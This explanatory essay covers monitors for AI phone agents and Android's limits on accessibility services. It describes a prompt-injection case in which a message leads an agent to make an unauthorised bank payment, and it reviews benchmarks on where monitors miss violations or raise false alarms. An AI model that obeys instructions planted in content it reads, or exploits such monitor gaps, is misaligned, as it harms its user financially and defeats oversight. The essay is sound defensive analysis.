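Suppose Nadia has a phone agent with access to her messages and banking app. Her friend Sam sends a message asking for £60 and giving his account number. The agent opens the message, opens the banking app, enters the account number and the amount, and presses "Confirm".

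In one version of the story, Nadia told the agent to pay Sam the £60 she owed him, using the details in his message. In the other, she asked only for a summary of her new messages, and the agent treated Sam's text as an instruction.

| Record | Nadia requested the payment | The message prompted the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Access to read and operate apps | The same |
| Taps, typing and apps opened | Messages, then the bank, then "Confirm" | The same |
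| Screens | The message and the payment form | The same |
| Network traffic | The agent's model and the bank | The same |
| Nadia's instruction | Pay Sam £60 | Summarise new messages |
| Source of the decision to pay | Nadia | The message |
| Source of the account number | A message that Nadia told the agent to use | A message that Nadia asked the agent to summarise |

A monitor with only the first four records cannot tell the payments apart. Even a detailed log does not help if it omits the information that distinguishes them. *CORA* (2026) describes a test environment for phone agents that logs screenshots, descriptions of the interface, actions, app names and times. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also records changes to files and permissions. All of this data would look much the same in both versions of Nadia's payment.

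The monitor needs the original instruction, stored where neither the agent nor any app can rewrite it. It also needs a record of where each important detail came from, especially the payee and the amount. The record of sources resembles a provenance graph, but it tracks pieces of text rather than processes and files. The agent's written reasoning can't replace the stored instruction or the record of sources, for the reasons given earlier.

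Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built MobileGrail, a monitor that keeps such a record in compact form. At every step, it records what the user has authorised, which instructions or actions conflict with that authorisation, and which operations the agent has completed. The list of completed operations lets the monitor detect when an agent repeats a payment that the user authorised only once. MobileGrail checks each proposed action against this record, the user's request and the current screen, without access to the agent's reasoning.

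In the researchers' example, an agent looks up a payee's number in WhatsApp at the second step of a transfer but selects a different recipient at the sixth. MobileGrail keeps only the three most recent steps in full, so by then it no longer has the WhatsApp screen. But the number is still in the record of authorised details, so the monitor can detect the mismatch.

The same researchers tested the value of this record on 35 pairs of actions. In each pair, the agent performed the same action once with the user's authorisation and once without it. A pair counted as correct only if the monitor allowed the authorised action and blocked the other. The monitor got 22 pairs right with the full record, but only 7 when they trained it without the notes on what the user had and hadn't authorised. That is no better than random guessing, which would get about nine right. The sample is small and the monitor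 used a small model, but the test closely resembles Nadia's case.

Keeping the history as an ordinary summary gave an intermediate result of 18 pairs. A summary can preserve the relevant facts but may not keep the user's instructions separate from text the agent found on the screen.

Even with a perfect record, a monitor cannot settle every case. If Nadia had said "deal with my messages", the monitor would have to decide whether that included sending money, and asking her would be safer than guessing. If a thief had written the message in Sam's name, the payment would match Nadia's explicit request but still go to the wrong person. A monitor that only compares actions with instructions cannot detect this, although a bank that checks the name on the account might.

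### How well monitors perform

Authorization also doesn't help when the user is the attacker. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* with CUAHarm, a test set of malicious user requests. It contains 52 tasks that an agent carries out on a computer, such as disabling a firewall, and 52 ordinary malicious prompts, such as a request for a fake news story. Four language models monitored nine agents, and a monitor succeeded if it recognised the task as malicious.

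The monitors recognised 77 per cent of the computer tasks on average, compared with about 94 per cent of the ordinary prompts. A single written answer is probably easier to judge than a series of small actions. Copying photographs to another folder, for example, may be part of a backup or preparation for stealing them.

The monitors did better when they could read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning. With only the actions, their average detection rate was about 65 per cent. The experiment supplied the instruction and the reasoning together, so it does not show which of them helped. The averages with and without this text also cover slightly different tasks, because the researchers left out immediate refusals when the monitors had only actions to judge. In at least one case, a monitor that saw only the actions recognised an attempt to overload and shut down a computer, but with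 the reasoning it wrongly concluded that this was a legitimate test.

Tian and colleagues improved detection by up to 13 per cent by having the monitor summarise individual interactions before judging the combined report. The newer of the two monitors compared gained more. A summary can reveal a pattern that no single action shows, but the MobileGrail results suggest that the summary should keep the user's words separate from everything else.

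CUAHarm's monitoring results cover only malicious tasks, so they provide no false-alarm rate. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) also includes harmless tasks. Its monitor is fast and does not use a language model. It checks an agent's planned tool calls against nine rules, searches their details for things like passwords, and uses a simple statistical model to help choose a response. It can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision.

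On AgentHarm, a public collection of agent tasks, NEXUS scored an F1 of 0.591. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful cases a monitor catches, and has a maximum of 1. The test had 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. NEXUS's precision was 0.508 and its recall 0.705, so it flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and 120 of the harmless ones. Flagging every task would have given a higher F1 of 0.667.

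The researchers had withheld the text of the requests from NEXUS, and the harmful and harmless tasks often used the same tools, so the monitor's task was like judging Nadia's payment from the taps alone. NEXUS did far better in a test with 100 planted instructions and 100 harmless counterparts, where its F1 was 0.995. The harmless plans in that test did not contain the unsafe step, so the difference was visible in the plan itself.

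Keeping a record of the session also helped NEXUS catch danger that built up over several turns. In 95 such sessions, it caught all 95 critical actions with the record and none when it judged each turn separately. It raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. However, the researchers wrote these sessions themselves and have not repeated the test on records of real use.

The newest results come from MobileVeto, the test set that accompanies MobileGrail. It pairs 210 runs in which a phone agent does something unauthorised with 210 in which it performs the same operations at the user's request. The simulated apps have working back ends, so the researchers could verify when a payment or other harmful change happened.

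| Monitor | Violations blocked | Harmless runs interrupted at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail (small enough for a phone) | 76.2% | 15.7% |
| OS-Sentinel, using Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 57.1% |

The best general models can thus distinguish most authorised actions from unauthorised ones when they have the request and clear rules. The researchers gave Gemini and Kimi detailed, app-specific rules with worked examples. Gemini had also acted as MobileGrail's teacher during training. Both monitors might perform worse with an unfamiliar app and shorter instructions.

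OS-Sentinel did much worse than Kimi-K2.6 alone, although it uses the same model. It adds fixed checks for changes to system files and for sensitive text, such as bank details and card numbers. It raises an alert if either the checks or the model finds a problem. Sun and colleagues reported improvements of 10 to 30 per cent over existing methods in their own tests, but Zhang and colleagues found that it reacted to signs of risk rather than to actual violations. For example, bank details appear on the screen whenever an agent makes a payment, whether or not the user asked for the payment.

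Even a monitor with Gemini's figures would raise many false alarms if violations were rare. If one task in 1,000 contained a violation, then in a million tasks it would stop about 955 violations and interrupt almost 76,000 harmless tasks, so only about 1 per cent of its interventions would be correct. The harmless runs in MobileVeto are designed to resemble attacks, so everyday tasks would probably cause fewer interruptions. If the false-alarm rate on everyday tasks were 0.1 per cent, nearly half of the interventions would be correct. Neither the violation rate nor the false-alarm rate is known for agents in daily use.

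### When to step in

If Nadia asked only for a summary, the monitor could intervene when the agent opened the banking app or wait until it was about to press "Confirm". MobileGrail labels an action "unsafe" only if that action commits the violation, but it may block the agent earlier, starting with the first action that no reasonable reading of the request explains. In this case, it could block the agent at any point from opening the banking app to pressing "Confirm".

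Many earlier monitors used a single label for both purposes. To make such a monitor act earlier, its designers had to label preparatory steps as unsafe, which could teach it to treat opening a banking app as a violation in itself. It would then interrupt Nadia's legitimate payment too.

During training, MobileGrail lost twice as many points for letting a violation through as for blocking an action too early. Under the decision rule discussed earlier, this ratio would justify a block once the probability of a violation exceeded one third. A designer might choose a lower threshold for large transfers. This stage of training reduced the share of violations that the monitor blocked too early from 11.0 to 5.2 per cent, but the share of harmless runs it interrupted rose slightly, from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent.

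A monitor can block an action without ending the user's task. When MobileGrail blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation of the conflict, and the agent can then return to the original request. In a live test of 110 tasks, adding the monitor cut completed attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack interrupted partway through counts as a partial success. The agent may already have opened a private message or filled in a form by then.

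Checking every action also takes time. The fastest version of MobileGrail took a median of 4.7 seconds per action on a phone, which would add more than a minute and a half to a task with 20 actions. Someone who relies on an agent because they can't operate the screen would have to wait. Checking only payments and other sensitive actions would be quicker, but the monitor might miss the earlier screen that showed the correct account number. Using Gemini over the internet took about as long, at 5.1 seconds, and caught more violations, but it meant sending every screen, including messages and bank balances, to another company.

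## Can platforms avoid the judgment by approving or confining tools?

Checking an agent's actions one at a time is slow and causes errors, so a platform may prefer to reduce the danger in advance. It can give accessibility access only to approved programs, or redesign that access so a malicious program gains little from it. Google has begun approving programs in this way for Android users who opt in, and researchers have built a prototype of the redesign.

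### Android's approved tools

Advanced Protection is a security mode that Google introduced with Android 16, mainly for people at high risk of attack, such as journalists and elected officials. A single switch turns on a group of protections. In Android 17, the mode also restricts accessibility services to verified apps in the accessibility tools category, according to *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026). Lee, a product manager at Google, describes abuse of these services as a primary route for fraud and scams.

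Under Google's policy page for developers, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, an app qualifies as an accessibility tool only if its primary purpose is to support people with disabilities. Screen readers and apps for switch, voice or braille input qualify. Google excludes antivirus software, automation tools, assistants, monitoring apps, cleaners, password managers and launchers (apps that replace the home screen). A general voice assistant does not qualify, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments.

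To apply, the developer adds a label to the service's configuration, states which disabilities the app serves and sends Google a video of the service in use. Google then decides. Its review matters because a trojan's developer could add the same label. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) mentioned only the label when it announced the restriction, but Lee specifies that the apps must be verified.

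Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a pre-release test of the restriction. With the mode on, the testers could not give accessibility access to dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating pop-ups. If such an app already has access, Android revokes it.

Advanced Protection is optional, but a user can't make an exception for one trusted app. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it* that the December update made several protections optional, including those for USB and Wi-Fi connections. The accessibility restriction is not one of them. The update also lets users pause the whole mode for three hours. That is long enough to install an app from outside the Play Store, but it doesn't help someone who needs an unapproved tool all day. It is also more than long enough for a trojan to gain its permissions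 if a scammer persuades the victim to pause the mode.

The person using the phone may not always be able to choose whether Advanced Protection is on. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced that organisations can now turn it on by policy for the devices they manage. An employee who relies on an unapproved tool might then have to ask their employer for an exception.

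### How Google arrived at this rule

Google first tried to impose a similar rule on the whole Play Store. Android Authority's *Google Play may lose some popular apps* (2017) reported that in November 2017 Google gave developers 30 days to explain how their use of accessibility services helped disabled people, or risk having their apps removed. The password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker were at risk, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). The blog post *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) objected that Google had not defined "disabilities".

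Google paused the deadline a month later. It told developers in an e-mail, published by Android Police (2017), that it was evaluating "responsible and innovative uses" of the services. In the meantime, SecurityWeek reported, developers had to tell users why an app needed the access. In *Google Wisely Pauses Move to Impose Accessibility Restrictions*, the same critic welcomed the pause and argued that access should depend on whether an app behaves honestly, not on whether it serves a particular group of people.

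Google introduced its current declaration system in 2021. Apps that are not accessibility tools may still use accessibility services, but they need Google's approval, a separate notice inside the app and the user's consent. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* predicted that this would reduce abuse but also make some developers remove innovative features.

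Store rules do not bind apps that users install from elsewhere, so Google also added restrictions to Android itself. Android 13 made it harder for these apps to obtain accessibility access. Esper, which sells device-management software, points out that nothing guarantees an app will use its accessibility service for the purpose it states. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) lists later measures. Android can stop users from granting accessibility access during a phone call, when a scammer may be giving them instructions. App developers can also mark parts of a screen as sensitive, which prevents potentially malicious apps from reading or operating them.

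These restrictions have not ended the abuse. RatHat and TZRat both came from outside the Play Store and still obtained accessibility access. Either the restrictions did not apply to the victims' phones or the attackers persuaded the victims to bypass them.

### What the rules mean for AI agents

Google Play does not allow a general AI agent to operate a phone through an accessibility service. Google's *Preview* of its October 2025 policy changes announced a clarification, effective 28 January 2026, that developers may not use the accessibility interface for an app that can "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute" actions. Google's reasons are that such an app can change settings without permission, bypass privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

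Google still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, such as an app that always performs one action after a particular trigger. It also exempts verified accessibility tools from the ban if the autonomous functions serve the app's core purpose of helping disabled people.

| Type of app | Use of an accessibility service under Play rules | Planning its own actions through the service | With Advanced Protection on |
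|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accessibility tool | Allowed | Allowed for its core purpose | Keeps access |
| Password manager, launcher or scripted automation | Allowed with approval, notice and consent | Prohibited | Loses access |
| General AI assistant | Allowed only for narrow, non-autonomous functions | Prohibited | Loses access |

The ban covers only one way of operating a phone, so it doesn't affect agents that use the debugging interface or, like Doubao, a system-level permission. A phone manufacturer can therefore build in an agent with abilities that an independent developer may not offer through an accessibility service in the Play Store. This may be reasonable if the manufacturer checks its agent more carefully, but the rule itself doesn't make that agent any safer.

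### Windows and macOS

Windows and macOS also restrict input from software, but neither reserves it for assistive tools. Windows stops an ordinary program from sending input to one with higher privileges, such as an administrator's tool. Assistive programs can get an exception if they carry a trusted digital signature and are installed in a protected folder. The signature identifies the publisher but does not show that the program helps disabled people. Windows generally lets programs with the same privileges send simulated input to each other without asking the user.

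macOS leaves the decision about each app to the user, so an unusual assistive tool doesn't need Apple to classify it as assistive. However, a user deceived by a scammer can approve a malicious program just as easily.

### Confining the tool

Huang and colleagues proposed letting apps keep accessibility access but limiting what they can do with it. In an ordinary accessibility app, one program detects the user's command, reads the screen and produces the result. Android cannot determine whether text from the screen is read aloud through the phone's loudspeaker or sent to a criminal's server.

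The design divides this work among up to three modules. A front-end module detects what the user wants, for example through the camera. An accessibility module reads or operates the other app. A back-end module produces output, such as speech. Each module runs in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment with only the permissions that module needs, so none has the whole combination of capabilities.

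The main app passes data between modules but normally cannot read it. The system keeps the data and gives the main app a reference to it. When the main app passes that reference to another module, the system checks where the data came from and whether that module may receive it.

The researchers rebuilt the core of TalkBack, Google's screen reader, in this form. It works in four steps:

1. The user touches an item on the screen.
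2. The accessibility module retrieves the item's text.
3. The main app receives a ticket for the text and passes it to the speech module.
4. The speech module exchanges the ticket for the text and reads it aloud.

The speech module can't use the network or save files. Even if its developer were malicious, it could not directly send a bank balance to a server.

They also converted EVA Facial Mouse, which lets people move a pointer and click with their head. The camera module calculates the pointer's position, and the accessibility module clicks whatever is there without seeing its text. A trojan normally has to find a button marked "Install" before pressing it, so withholding the text makes an attack much harder.

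A malicious module could still click at a fixed position, which would work if the right button happened to be there. The system can compare each click with the position the camera module reported, but this works only if the camera module is trustworthy. The paper suggests that a trusted supplier could provide such modules, which would bring back some reliance on approval.

### What confinement costs

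Converting the two apps required changing roughly a tenth of each app's code. Developers of banking apps and other ordinary software would not have to change anything. The researchers measured the added delay on a Pixel 2 XL phone, running each version 20 times.

| App | Code changed | Original delay | Delay with confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkBack | Over 3,000 of about 27,000 lines | 10.75 ms | 18.55 ms |
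| EVA Facial Mouse | Over 1,000 of about 9,000 lines | 15.60 ms | 29.50 ms |

A person would not notice the extra 8 or 14 milliseconds, even though these are increases of 73 and 89 per cent. The test screen had only one piece of text and one button. The original operation would take longer on a more complicated screen, so the relative increase would probably be smaller.

There is much less evidence on compatibility. It comes from two apps, and for TalkBack the researchers moved only touch-based reading with the default settings. They tested whether the modules worked and how fast they were, but did not test whether disabled people could use the converted tools as easily as before.

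The design also asks users to approve rules about which data may go where. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people have handled much simpler permission requests poorly, and leave this problem to later work. Someone who needs help to operate a phone would have to approve the rules before getting that help, unless the phone came with suitable ones.

Confinement works best for tools with a narrow flow of data, such as a screen reader that only needs to turn text into speech. The researchers found no equally good solution for utility apps that press a series of buttons, because malware navigating the settings may look the same. An AI phone agent is probably even harder to confine. It has to read the screen to choose what to press, so withholding the text would disable it. The system could limit which servers receive the text, but an agent allowed to operate a banking app can make a harmful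 payment without sending anything to an unknown server.

### Who pays for the errors

Fraud victims are harmed when access is too easy to obtain, and the strongest argument for requiring approval is that later intervention may come too late. In the few minutes before a monitor detects the abuse, a trojan may steal a password and, like most of the malware in the DVa study, block its own removal. Refusing access at the start prevents this and does not depend on the victim recognising a scam.

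But a strict rule also blocks many legitimate apps. Diao and colleagues studied Play Store apps with accessibility services, which they collected in 2018. If Google had applied the Advanced Protection rule to those apps, between about 78 and 97 per cent would have lost access, depending on how many of those with vague descriptions qualified. The Play Store has changed since then, but the calculation shows why a rule that suits people at high risk would be much more disruptive as a default for everyone.

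Google built a separate autofill system for password managers, so they can fill in a login form without general access to the screen. In its current policy, Google also tells developers to use a narrower interface wherever one can do the job. This seems the fairest kind of restriction, because users keep the function while the app loses access it doesn't need. Automation apps often have no such alternative, so their users have to choose between the app and Advanced Protection.

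Disabled people who use well-known screen readers should notice little change. The risk is greater for those who have adapted a general tool to their own needs, such as someone who can't use their hands and operates the phone through a voice assistant or an automation app. Google categorizes apps by the developer's purpose, but an app that is a convenience for most of its users can be indispensable for one of them. By the cost rule discussed earlier, blocking that person's only means of using the phone would require very strong evidence of malice, but the approval rule doesn't depend on any evidence about the individual case.

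These errors are also harder to count than fraud. A stolen payment leaves a bank record and perhaps a police report, while someone who can't turn on a tool may simply stop using it. A platform that relies on reports of harm will therefore probably underestimate how much harm its refusals cause.

Even when their tools qualify, small developers have to complete the declaration, make the video and repeat the process if they change how the app uses the service. According to *New Play Store requirements force app developers to publish their addresses online* (Simons, 2026), developers who offer apps in Europe and the UK must also disclose a phone number and a physical address, not a PO box. At least one was considering renting an office for this reason. In January 2027, Google will extend worldwide both developer verification and a more complicated process for installing apps from outside the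 store. A volunteer who writes a switch-control app for a few people has fewer resources for this than a company does.

Security scanners can also misjudge legitimate software, so a store that removed every app flagged by even one scanner could remove legitimate ones. When Huang and colleagues checked their sample of ordinary apps, one of 60 scanning engines flagged Avira, which is itself a security product. They did not think the result worth reporting to Google, but they removed Avira from their sample as a precaution.

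The critic's 2017 proposal to judge apps by their honesty would avoid many of these drawbacks. But Google would need a reliable way to recognise honest behaviour, and the detectors described earlier do not provide one. Approval by purpose is easier to apply and more predictable for developers, though it excludes some honest apps by design. Keeping the strictest version optional is a sensible compromise as long as the user, not only an employer, can make the choice.

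### When an approved tool goes wrong

An approved tool can still act against its user. Google allows verified accessibility tools to plan and carry out actions autonomously, and Advanced Protection lets them keep their access. An AI agent designed for blind people could qualify for both. Like the phone agents discussed earlier, it might follow an instruction planted in a message, and reviewers who check the app before release can't see the messages it will read later.

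Google therefore also continues to monitor behaviour. It announced that its Live Threat Detection would warn users if an app used its accessibility permission to continuously display imperceptible content, which could trick them into an unintended action. On Android 17, a related system looks for known patterns of abuse as they happen, and Google can send it new rules without a full update.

Approval can make this monitoring harder because, if the review works, malicious programs are rarer among approved tools than among other apps, so a larger share of alerts about approved tools will be false. Those false alerts will flag software that disabled people use. For approved tools, a monitor would do better to check individual actions with serious consequences, such as a payment to a new recipient, than to treat broad access as suspicious.
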